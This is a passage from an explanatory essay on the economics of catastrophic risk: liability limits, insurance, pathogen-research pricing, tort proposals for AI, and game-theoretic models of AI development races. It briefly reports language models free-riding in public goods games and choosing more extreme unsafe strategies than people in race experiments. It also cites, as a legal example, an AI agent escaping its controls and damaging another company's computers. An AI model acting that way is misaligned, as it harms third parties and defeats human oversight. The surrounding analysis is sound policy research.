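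Huynh and colleagues also simulated what happens when players copy whichever model earns more. Within a single group of six, the model that contributes least always earns the most, so copying spreads it. At 90 per cent risk, groups formed this way would reach the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for groups of models chosen at random. In a larger population whose members mix between groups, copying favoured the reliable Gemini model at moderate and high risk.

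None of this is good evidence about people, and five models in one game, with ten games per condition, aren't much evidence about language models in general either. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models built to reason at length become free riders in public goods games, so generosity in one type of model may not carry over to another. The results matter mainly if people let such models make shared decisions for them.

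Researchers have also begun to study races in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people played rival companies that could develop a technology safely or take a faster, unsafe route. Games lasted at least five rounds and averaged ten, and the player who had taken more steps by the end won. The paper reports that falling behind led players to take the unsafe option. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) cautions that the evidence on this point is exploratory. It put frontier language models through the same kind of race and found that they followed more extreme policies than people did. It also warns that a model can match the human rate of unsafe choices while miscalculating the state of the game, which is a good reason not to substitute models for human subjects.

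### From students to states

The obvious objection to these experiments is that students with €40 may not behave as governments do. The experimenter gave them the money, so losing it left nobody worse off than before. People facing death might be far more careful, but they might also find the sacrifices harder, since real precautions can lead to lost jobs and votes. It is therefore unclear which way the laboratory results are biased.

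Governments can negotiate for years and link one agreement to another, which should make cooperation easier for them than for Barrett and Dannenberg's players, who had a single round of announcements. But the players were equals who knew the odds and could see at the end exactly what each had contributed. Countries have unequal stakes and often disagree about whether a threshold exists. For engineered pandemics or advanced AI, they don't even have an agreed unit for adding up their efforts. The condition with an uncertain threshold, in which groups almost always failed, is therefore probably the better guide to such dangers.

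The players also weren't all students. Hauser and colleagues recruited theirs through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for short tasks, according to Evonomics. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, made the setup a little more like international politics by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three.

Another difference is harder to remove: in the threshold games, everyone who held back money risked the full penalty himself. The players in Milinski's game could lose everything they had kept, and no one outside the game was at risk. The laboratory in the bird flu example, by contrast, would bear almost none of the damage from an accident.

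## Dangerous activities and limited liability

The laboratory in the bird flu example could lose only the $200 million it owned, however many people an accident killed. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how such a limit changes behaviour even when the law makes people pay for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would create a $100,000 liability exactly like one that would create a $30,000 liability, because either would cost him everything he has.

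Large companies are in the same position if the harm is big enough. Suppose a firm owns $50 billion and is considering a project with a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the firm's expected loss is only $0.5 billion, because it can lose no more than the $50 billion it owns. If the project would earn $1 billion, the firm gains on average by going ahead, even though the expected harm is a hundred times the profit.

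### Too much activity and too little care

The limit leads firms to take on projects they should avoid and to run them too carelessly. Suppose a firm with assets *y* spends *x* on care and has a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that causes harm *ℓ*. A planner would minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*ℓ*, but a firm that must pay for any harm it causes and cares only about average outcomes minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*.

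With the risk curve from the ten-country example, the planner reduces the risk to *k*/*ℓ* and the firm reduces it to *k*/*y*. The firm therefore runs *ℓ*/*y* times the optimal risk, here 200 times, as if it were one of 200 equal countries. Suppose the risk starts at 1 per cent and every $100 million spent on care cuts the remaining risk by about 63 per cent. The firm spends $161 million and reduces the risk to 0.2 per cent, while the planner would spend $691 million and reduce it to 0.001 per cent. The additional $530 million would have reduced the expected harm from $20 billion to $0.1 billion.

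These figures are based on strict liability, under which an injurer pays for the harm however careful he was. Under a negligence rule, he pays only if he took less care than the law requires. Shavell finds that this gives injurers a stronger incentive to be careful, because taking due care removes their liability. Some will take full care even though their assets are worth less than the harm they might cause.

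But the firm in the example would still be negligent, because due care costs it $691 million, while carelessness costs it $161 million plus an expected loss of $100 million. Due care would be cheaper only if the firm had more than about $3.7 trillion in assets. A negligence rule also requires someone to prove fault, which prosecutors could not do after the Pirbright outbreak. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) points out that the comparison between the two rules can also change when care costs money rather than effort.

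### What shrinks the bill further

Shareholders have limited liability, so if a company cannot pay its victims, the victims usually cannot claim the shareholders' other property. A company can get the same protection by putting dangerous work into a subsidiary. If the subsidiary has $1 billion in assets, the group's expected loss from the project falls from $500 million to $10 million, unless a court holds the parent company responsible.

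Some laws also cap liability directly, as the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does for nuclear power in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each site must have $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of at most $24.7 million. The insurance and contributions together cap liability at about $16.3 billion per accident. Congress would decide who paid for any damage above the cap.

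The Fukushima disaster of 2011 involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident in the United States would be limited to $47.8 billion, leaving at least $42 billion uncovered.

Critics call the cap a subsidy. Supporters reply that victims can count on prompt compensation, since plant owners must give up most of their legal defences after a serious release. No accident has yet led to claims above the first layer of insurance. The largest claims, from Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

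The shared fund probably holds more money than victims could get from a single bankrupt utility. But the owner of the plant that failed pays no more per reactor into the fund than any other owner, so the fund gives that owner little reason to prevent the worst accidents. The owner would also lose the plant, which may matter more. Contractors who run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites have even less to fear from lawsuits because the government covers their whole liability, although it can fine or prosecute them for breaking safety rules.

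Sometimes nobody can tell who caused the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish an injurer who escapes detection from one who cannot pay. The remedies differ. If courts catch one injurer in four, they can restore the incentive to take care by charging four times the harm, but only if the injurer has the money. When a court knows which companies made a type of product but not whose product caused the harm, it can sometimes divide the damages among them by market share. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016), in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, suggest this might help when nobody can trace a disaster to a particular research project.

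Finally, the catastrophe may destroy the courts or kill everyone who could sue. The table applies these limits in turn to the $50 billion firm, using the nuclear cap. The odds in the last two rows are invented.

| What limits the firm's loss | Firm's expected loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so it pays for all the harm | $100 billion |
| It can lose only the $50 billion it owns | $500 million |
| The law caps its liability at $16.3 billion | $163 million |
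| Courts trace the harm to it one time in four | $41 million |
| Half of such catastrophes leave no working court | $20 million |

### Owners who would die too

If the catastrophe would kill everyone, liability gives the firm no reason to take care. A chief executive might accept a small chance of dying for a large enough fortune, but most shareholders have far less to gain, so they might restrain him.

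Suppose a project would double the value of the firm's shares but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. At $10 million per statistical life, each owner should want at least $100,000 to accept the danger. Each would gain the current value of their shares, so a saver with $20,000 in shares should oppose the project and a founder with $5 billion should support it. Companies normally count votes by share, so it would take 250,000 such savers to match the founder's votes. A saver who sold her shares in protest would face the same danger without the profit.

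Owners have even less reason to fear for their own lives when the catastrophe would kill fewer people. If it would kill 1 per cent of humanity, each owner's risk of dying from it is 1 in 10,000, which he should accept for about $1,000. The courts would probably survive, but they could still take no more than the firm owned.

### Taxes, insurance and licences

Pigou's remedy was a tax, which here would equal the expected harm to outsiders. The firm pays before anything goes wrong, so the tax can work even when the risk is extinction. If the government lowers the tax as the risk falls, the firm also has a reason to take more care.

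However, eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, so even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would call for a tax of $80 billion. (The $10 million figure is probably too high, because it is an American rate that most people could not afford to pay.) At a 1 per cent chance, the tax would be $800 trillion, which is several times what the world produces in a year and would amount to a ban.

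A ban might be the right result, but the tax is based only on the harm. Jones and Bostrom found that people might accept considerable danger for longer lives. A developer would collect only a small part of that benefit, so a tax on the harm with no credit for the wider gains could stop projects that a planner would approve. A national government could instead set the tax too low. If the US government counted only American lives, it would set the tax at about 4 per cent of the full amount.

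Under strict liability, the government does not need to estimate the risk in advance, because a court can measure the damage afterward. Strict liability therefore does nothing to prevent extinction, since no court would remain to award damages. For smaller disasters, it stops working once the damage exceeds the firm's assets.

Compulsory insurance extends liability to the insurer's assets. It has to be compulsory because people who cannot pay for the harm they might cause have little reason to insure against it. In Shavell's example, the man with $30,000 would spend seven tenths of the premium for full cover on losses he would never bear himself. But insurance can make carelessness worse, because a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take care unless its insurer can see how careful it is and charge more for carelessness. It is easier for an insurer to check whether a power station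 has installed a safety device than to check how well it trains its staff.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also warns that financial requirements can exclude people who ought to take part. His earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could do millions of dollars of damage but whose expected damage is $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an operator willing to pay the $100,000.

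Insurance fails for a different reason when the risk is extinction. The insurer would never have to pay the claim, so competition would push the part of the premium that covers this risk towards zero.

Licensing does not depend on a firm's ability to pay damages, and a regulator can refuse a licence before the danger exists. But Shavell notes that regulators may not know which precautions to require, and that a firm that follows the rules pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it may still do too much of the dangerous work. Criminal penalties can back up the rules, since prison can deter people who have no money to lose. Licensing also has an advantage over a tax for extinction-level risks, because the regulator only needs to know whether the danger exceeds an acceptable level, while a government setting a tax needs to know how large the danger is.

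### A price for pathogen research

Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways of adding the expected harm from dangerous pathogen research to the cost of a grant. In one, the law makes laboratories strictly liable for accidents and requires them to buy insurance. In the other, a public body estimates the expected harm, converts deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, and charges the laboratory that amount. This charge can also cover the danger that terrorists will use published results, though a court could hardly hold the laboratory responsible for such an attack.

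Farquhar and colleagues do not set a price, but published risk estimates imply a range. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites Gryphon Scientific's estimate that accidents in this type of research in the United States have a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a global pandemic. Gryphon also estimated that laboratory outbreaks of natural flu strains could kill between 4 and 80 million people. Multiplying the low figures gives 80 expected deaths a year, and multiplying the high ones gives 80,000. At $10 million per death, the charge for the whole American field would be between $800 million and $800 billion a year. Gryphon thought deliberate misuse about as serious as accidents, so including it would roughly double the charge.

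Other estimates are even further apart. Michael Selgelid's ethical analysis, *Gain-of-Function Research*, reports that Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby expected between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each year that one high-containment laboratory did this work. Ron Fouchier, who ran some of the H5N1 experiments, expected one pandemic in 33 billion years. The first estimate implies an annual charge of $20 billion to $14 trillion, while Fouchier's implies about $24,000 even if the pandemic killed 80 million people.

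It is unclear whether anyone can price such a risk. Farquhar and colleagues reply that insurers already cover terrorism and cyberattacks, and that an explicit estimate at least lets people see what they disagree about. This is a good argument for including the risk, since leaving it out amounts to pricing it at zero. But it does not help anyone choose between $24,000 and $14 trillion, and whoever makes that choice in effect decides whether the laboratory opens.

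Another objection is that a pandemic could bankrupt the insurers. In *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, Pielke compares the estimated $16 trillion cost of Covid-19 with the $638 billion of capital in the reinsurance market in 2022. He therefore accepts, as do Farquhar and colleagues, that insurance would need a cap, with the state or the public bearing losses above it. Farquhar and colleagues also criticise the nuclear fund because plant owners need not set their contributions aside in advance, so the money may not be there when a disaster happens. They suggest catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put up the money first and lose it if the disaster happens.

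Capped insurance could still improve decisions. If the bird flu laboratory had to insure against the first $200 billion of harm, a fair premium would be $2 million, twice what the experiment was worth to it. The laboratory would then drop the experiment, even though the insurance covered only a fifth of the harm.

The charge might also deter useful research. Farquhar and colleagues would increase research budgets to compensate, so that funding shifts to safer projects without shrinking the field. They argue that governments already pay for outbreaks, but later and less predictably. Some work might move to countries without a charge, but they expect many scientists to prefer the leading laboratories, and suggest that journals could ask for proof of insurance. They would also forbid insurers to raise premiums after a laboratory reports a near miss, because higher premiums would give laboratories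 a reason to hide near misses.

### Punitive damages for AI developers

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a different way to charge developers for a catastrophe before it happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that resembles a possible catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked. Weil also wants strict liability for some AI harms. The law already imposes it on "abnormally dangerous" activities, for which Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

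Suppose that each year a system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a small accident and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The catastrophe's expected cost is $10 billion a year. To make the developer bear that cost through small accidents alone, the court has to charge

punitive damages = (chance of catastrophe × its cost) / chance of a small accident

which comes to $100 billion per accident. A developer with $50 billion cannot pay this, so the judgment-proof problem returns. If small accidents happened in half of all years, the damages would be $20 billion, which it could pay. The proposal therefore works best when warnings are common compared with the catastrophes they precede.

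In the discussion of his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil concedes that the threat of damages will not deter developers enough if they expect few near misses. He therefore also proposes insurance requirements that rise with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not train or deploy a system until an insurer offered it an affordable policy. This would help if the developer's executives underestimated the danger, but the insurer would still ignore any catastrophe for which it could never be made to pay.

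Punitive damages could also encourage developers to remove the small failures that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. This resembles the worry about laboratories hiding near misses, although an accident with outside victims is harder to hide. Weil recognises this problem and would award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. An AI agent that escaped its controls and damaged another company's computers might qualify, while a chatbot that libelled someone probably would not. Courts would need technical evidence to tell such cases apart, and AI researchers may disagree about that evidence.

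American law was far from this scheme when Weil described it in 2024. Victims generally had to prove that the developer had been negligent, and it was not enough to argue that it should not have released the system. Punitive damages required malice or recklessness, and courts had never based them on harm that had not happened. Weil thought judges could extend strict liability to AI without legislation, but that the change to punitive damages would more likely require it. He was still presenting the scheme as a proposal in February 2026, at a talk announced in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

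The European Union went further on strict liability. A 2024 directive extended the EU's rules on defective products to software, including AI, and gave member states until December 2026 to put them into national law. Victims still have to show that the product was defective, and the directive does not charge developers for disasters that have not happened. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on liability for AI.

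Legal scholars disagree about how much to expect from lawsuits. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI properly. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals most directly with the central problem, the risk that developers impose on others. His argument is stronger for accidents that developers can pay for, since developers often know more than regulators about how to prevent them. The case for licensing is stronger for extinction, because a regulator can act without waiting for a smaller accident.

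## Races in which each competitor chooses its safety once

A firm with no competitors may still neglect safety, because outsiders would bear most of the harm. Competition adds another reason, since time spent on precautions may let a rival finish first. In the simplest models of such races, each competitor chooses its level of safety once, with no chance to pause or react to the others, and the best performer usually wins.

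### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers deploy nothing, so their safety levels do not affect the danger.

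A team's payoff depends on how the race ends:

- 1 if its own AI works safely
- 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works safely
- 0 if there is a disaster

Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity". It is 0 when a team doesn't care who wins, and 1 when a rival's safe victory is as bad to the team as a disaster. If a team values winning safely *V* more than losing safely, and losing safely *L* more than a disaster, then *e* is *V*/(*V* + *L*). So a team that fears disaster ten times as much as it wants to win has an enmity of about 0.09.

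### When everyone knows who is ahead

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the follower's payoff is (1 − *e*)*s* on average. To win instead, the follower has to make up the difference in capability by being less safe than the leader by slightly more than *D*, which gives it almost *s* − *D*. It has no reason to overtake as long as

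(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *D*, or *s* ≤ *D*/*e*

The leader can therefore be as safe as *D*/*e* without tempting the follower to undercut it. The risk of disaster is 1 − *D*/*e* if *D* is less than *e*, and zero otherwise.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the risk is 60 per cent. The follower gets half of 0.4, or 0.2, by letting the leader win, and could get no more than 0.2 by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower would get 0.25 by staying behind but almost 0.3 by overtaking, so it would overtake and the leader would lose. If enmity is 1, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.2 and still win, and the risk is 80 per cent.

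Anything that makes losing less painful therefore reduces the danger. Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects, shared discoveries and common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a similar model to study a promise by AI firms to share extraordinary profits. If such a promise lowered enmity from 1 to 0.5, it would cut the risk in the example from 80 to 60 per cent.

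### Why all of the risk comes from rivalry

A planner would have both teams choose complete safety. The leader, ahead by 0.2, would still win. With enmity at 0.5, its payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. The optimum is therefore zero risk even if the planner counts only the two teams, so the risk gap is the full 60 per cent.

But the optimal risk is zero only because caution's sole drawback in this model is that it worsens a team's position in the race. Caution requires no money, and nobody dies while waiting for the technology. In Bostrom's example, where people do die during the delay, the optimal risk for people now alive is about 19 per cent, so a race that ended with a 60 per cent risk would exceed it by about 41 percentage points.

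The model shows how rivalry can make teams less safe than any of them would like, but it can't show how much risk they should accept or whether the race brings the technology too soon.

### What the teams know

To study the effect of information, Armstrong and colleagues suppose that each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. The difference between the best and worst possible teams is *µ* times the advantage from abandoning all precautions, so the larger *µ* is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.

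If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all teams choose the same safety level. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But its AI is also more dangerous by *ε* if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or the teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

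If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability *c* chooses

*s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams take more risk.

If everyone knows every team's capabilities, the top team's safety depends on its lead over the second team, as before. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with enmity set to 0.5 and averages over the capabilities the teams might have.

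| Importance of skill (*µ*) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

In every row, the race is safest when the teams don't know how they compare. Two such teams have little to gain by cutting corners, since either might be far ahead or hopelessly behind. Each would prefer that neither team learn where it stands.

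Revealing rivals' capabilities to teams that already know their own can raise or lower the risk. When skill matters a lot, as in the last two rows, openness is more dangerous. If teams know only their own capabilities, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. If they also know their rivals' capabilities, there is danger whenever the best two teams are close in capability, which is much more likely. When skill matters less, openness can help, because a team that sees it has a clear lead can be more careful without losing that lead.

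Armstrong and colleagues thought the case of complete ignorance was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Today's developers sell systems that their rivals can test, so they know far more about each other.

These results concern what teams know about capabilities, not precautions. Inspectors can check safety equipment without revealing who is ahead, and teams could not enforce an agreement to be careful without some such check.

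### More teams

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, adding teams raises the risk, because each team is less likely to win and suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. When *µ* is 1 and enmity is 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, but five choose a safety level of 0.4.

If all capabilities are known, adding teams narrows the average gap between the two most capable teams, which is *µ*/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams. With *µ* at 1, the average gap falls from about 0.33 with two teams to 0.17 with five.

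The effect can reverse if each team knows only its own capability. In the last two rows of the table, moving from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. Only weak teams take risks here, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend merging teams in most situations.

### Races that depend partly on luck

The version with known capabilities gives implausible results when teams are closely matched. If two teams are exactly equal, *D* is zero and disaster is certain, however little they dislike each other. With an enmity of only 0.09, a lead of 0.01 still leaves a risk of 89 per cent. The team with the highest score always wins, so even a tiny sacrifice of safety can decide a race between close rivals.

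Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the outcome depend partly on luck. In their model two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and a state with score *k*₁ beats one with score *k*₂ with probability

1/(1 + *e*xp[−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)])

where exp is the exponential function. The number *m* measures how "decisive" the race is. At 0, the winner is random, and as *m* grows the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

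If two states are equally capable and know it, the payoffs imply a safety level of 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the effect when enmity is 1.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance that a score higher by 0.2 wins | Risk of disaster with equal states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0% |
| 4 | 69% | 50% |
| 10 | 88% | 80% |
| 40 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Even complete enemies choose full safety if cutting corners does little to help them win. If enmity is only 0.09, competitors choose full safety for any *m* up to about 22. Fear of a shared disaster therefore restrains rivals much better when the race involves some luck.

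Luck also changes the effect of openness. When a race is less decisive, states that know they are close have much less reason to cut corners, so openness becomes safer. In one example, with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer than secrecy when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. But in the most decisive races in this example, secrecy barely lowers the risk, which Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put at about 49 per cent under both openness and secrecy.

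Emery-Xu and colleagues consider races in which the loser's work can also cause a disaster, for instance because both states test the technology. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is 1 and the two contribute equally to the danger, the safety level falls from 0.8 to 0.4. A state's own precautions then remove only part of the danger it faces if it wins, so it has less reason to give up speed for them.

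Their historical examples are suggestive at best. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. As the estimates narrowed and success looked more certain, governments made the research secret and sped it up. This fits the claim that decisive races are more dangerous, although the war also gave governments other reasons to hurry.

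The missile race of the 1950s fits the model less well. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this belief led the United States to build missiles quickly, as the model predicts for a state that thinks it is weak but doesn't know its rival's true strength. But by 1961 American officials had learned that the United States had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Under the model, a state that knew it was so far ahead should have slowed down. The example also concerns how many weapons a state built, not how safely it developed a new technology.

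### When the most reckless competitor decides

The leaders of the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn doubts that anyone could know the risk so precisely. A later hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the energy its designers had calculated, because they had misjudged one of its ingredients.

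In Polborn's model, *N* players each choose how few restrictions to put on a new technology. Fewer restrictions make it stronger, but beyond some unknown threshold it causes a catastrophe that hits everyone. Unlike in *Racing to the Precipice*, all the players use their technology, so the danger depends on whoever imposes the fewest restrictions. If there is no catastrophe, a player with strength *x* wins with probability

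*x*^*α* / (the sum of all players' *x*^*α*)

where *α* measures how much a small advantage matters. A player's payoff is −1 in a catastrophe, 0 for losing safely and *π* for winning.

A player who is more cautious than the most reckless rival gains by loosening its restrictions to match. Its technology becomes stronger, and the risk doesn't rise because the rival's choice already determines it. All players therefore end up with the same restrictions, even if some want to win much less than others, and the safest equilibrium depends only on the player who wants to win most. Complete recklessness by everyone is also always an equilibrium, because no player can reduce the danger alone.

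Suppose *π* is 0.1 for everyone, and the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to *x*. Each player would accept a risk of up to about 9 per cent to turn certain defeat into certain victory. The table shows the lowest risk the players can sustain in equilibrium. A technology 10 per cent stronger than a single rival's wins 57 per cent of the time when *α* is 3 and 95 per cent of the time when *α* is 30.

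| Players | *α* = 3 | *α* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 3​8% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34% |

With *α* at 30, two rivals run a 42 per cent risk of catastrophe, and each has an equal chance of winning the prize. The prize would not justify a 10 per cent risk even if they were certain to win it, so both would rather lose safely than compete at this level of risk. A single developer would take no risk, because it would win anyway.

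Polborn concludes that two competitors are the worst case. With more players, a slight loosening of restrictions is less likely to change who wins, while a catastrophe is almost as bad for each player as before. This holds in the table, but the effect is weaker than his formula suggests. For ten players and an *α* of 30, the formula gives 21 per cent, but it is based only on whether a slight loosening would benefit a player. At that level, a player would gain from a larger loosening that put it well ahead of all nine rivals.

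The conclusion also depends on the same threshold applying to every project, which makes ten projects with the same restrictions no more dangerous than two. If each project could fail for its own reasons, extra projects would add danger. For example, if each had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 4 per cent with two projects and about 18 per cent with ten.

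### Racing for a prize not worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race that is more dangerous with more competitors. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe, but delays the AGI's arrival.

If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

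A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a safe victory is worth $1 trillion to a firm's owners, and a catastrophe would cost them $10 trillion, including the value they put on their own lives. If whoever wins has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the possible outcomes for one firm are:

| Outcome | Expected value to the firm |
|---|---|
| It reaches AGI first | −$1.2 trillion |
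| A rival reaches AGI first | −$2 trillion |
| Nobody builds AGI | 0 |

The firm would prefer that nobody build AGI, but if its rivals will build it anyway, winning is $0.8 trillion better than losing. On these numbers, winning stops being worthwhile in itself once the chance of catastrophe passes about 9 per cent. A few firms might stay below that level, but a larger number might push each other past it.

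This may explain why executives who warn about AI still hurry to build it. Bueno de Mesquita adds, in an account of the paper published by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), that their firms may have selfish reasons to ask for regulation, because a rule that slows everyone reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety. The explanation assumes that one firm dropping out would barely change the danger. A firm far enough ahead of its rivals could delay AGI by stopping, so it would have a much weaker excuse for continuing.

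### Policies for a race

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several policies can help in some circumstances. One is to let firms credibly commit to more safety, because their rivals then slow down too.

A similar commitment can work in *Racing to the Precipice*, even though it means the follower wins. Suppose the leader is ahead by only 0.1 and enmity is 0.5. Without a commitment, the risk is 80 per cent, and the payoffs are 0.2 for the leader and 0.1 for the follower. If the leader could commit to complete safety before the follower chose, the follower would win with a safety level of almost 0.9. The risk would fall to about 10 per cent, and the payoffs would rise to about 0.45 for the leader and 0.9 for the follower. If enmity were 1, however, the leader would not make this commitment, because it would get nothing from a rival's victory.

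Mergers can also reduce the pressure to hurry, but they would remove only the risk that comes from rivalry.

Limits on computing power can make AGI safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the number of firms is above the critical level. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it also makes AGI less dangerous, since extra resources can leave room for both speed and safety. With many, it makes AGI more dangerous, plausibly because richer rivals bring a bad outcome closer, which makes winning more urgent. A tax on AI chips, which Jones has suggested to fund safety research, could therefore make a race among a few firms more dangerous unless enough of the money went back into safety.

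Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see a role for a public project that puts safety ahead of speed. The project adds a competitor, but it may win and stop others from deploying something worse, and it may encourage private firms to be more careful. It helps only if it has at least one of these effects. It would not help in Polborn's earlier model, where the most reckless player sets the danger for everyone.

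Competition can also slow firms down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a firm may delay entering the market to learn from its rivals' experiments. They find that deploying too early becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike.

### Competitors, information and resources compared

The models disagree mainly because they hold different things fixed.

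| Model | More competitors | Knowing rivals' capabilities | More resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Usually raises risk | Raises or lowers it, depending on enmity and the importance of skill | If capabilities are known, no effect when all teams gain equally; more risk when the second team catches up |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Not studied, as there are two states | Lowers risk if luck matters enough; can raise it in decisive races | If capabilities are known, no effect when both states gain equally |
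| Polborn | Raises risk from one to two, then lowers it | Not its subject | Not its subject |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Raises risk if total resources are fixed | Not its subject | Brings AGI sooner; the effect on its danger depends on the number of firms |

In the entries on resources for Armstrong and Emery-Xu, extra resources count as extra capability. A grant to the leader therefore makes those races safer, while a grant to the second team makes them more dangerous until that team catches up with the leader.

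The results on information assume that competitors cannot respond to what their rivals do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports Fudenberg and Koh's finding that, when firms can pause and react, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Secrecy might therefore reduce risk-taking when each competitor decides only once, but prevent cooperation when competitors can respond to each other.

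Researchers agree more about the effect of the first rival than about the effect of later ones. A second competitor creates the pressure to cut corners, but the effect of a tenth depends on whether it brings new resources and whether its technology could fail independently of the others'. If ten AI developers merged into two, danger would fall in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model and rise in Polborn's. The case for merging is stronger if the developers' systems could fail independently, because fewer projects would then mean fewer chances of disaster.

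## Whether fear of a shared catastrophe slows a race

The competitors in an AI race would suffer from a disaster along with everyone else, but theorists disagree about whether the threat of a bad enough disaster would stop them racing. In some models, a worse potential disaster makes restraint possible, while in another it has no effect on when competitors deploy a dangerous technology, or can even make them deploy it sooner.

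### When a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that can each develop AGI at a baseline speed or at a faster speed that neglects safety. The first to get AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for the added danger of catastrophe.

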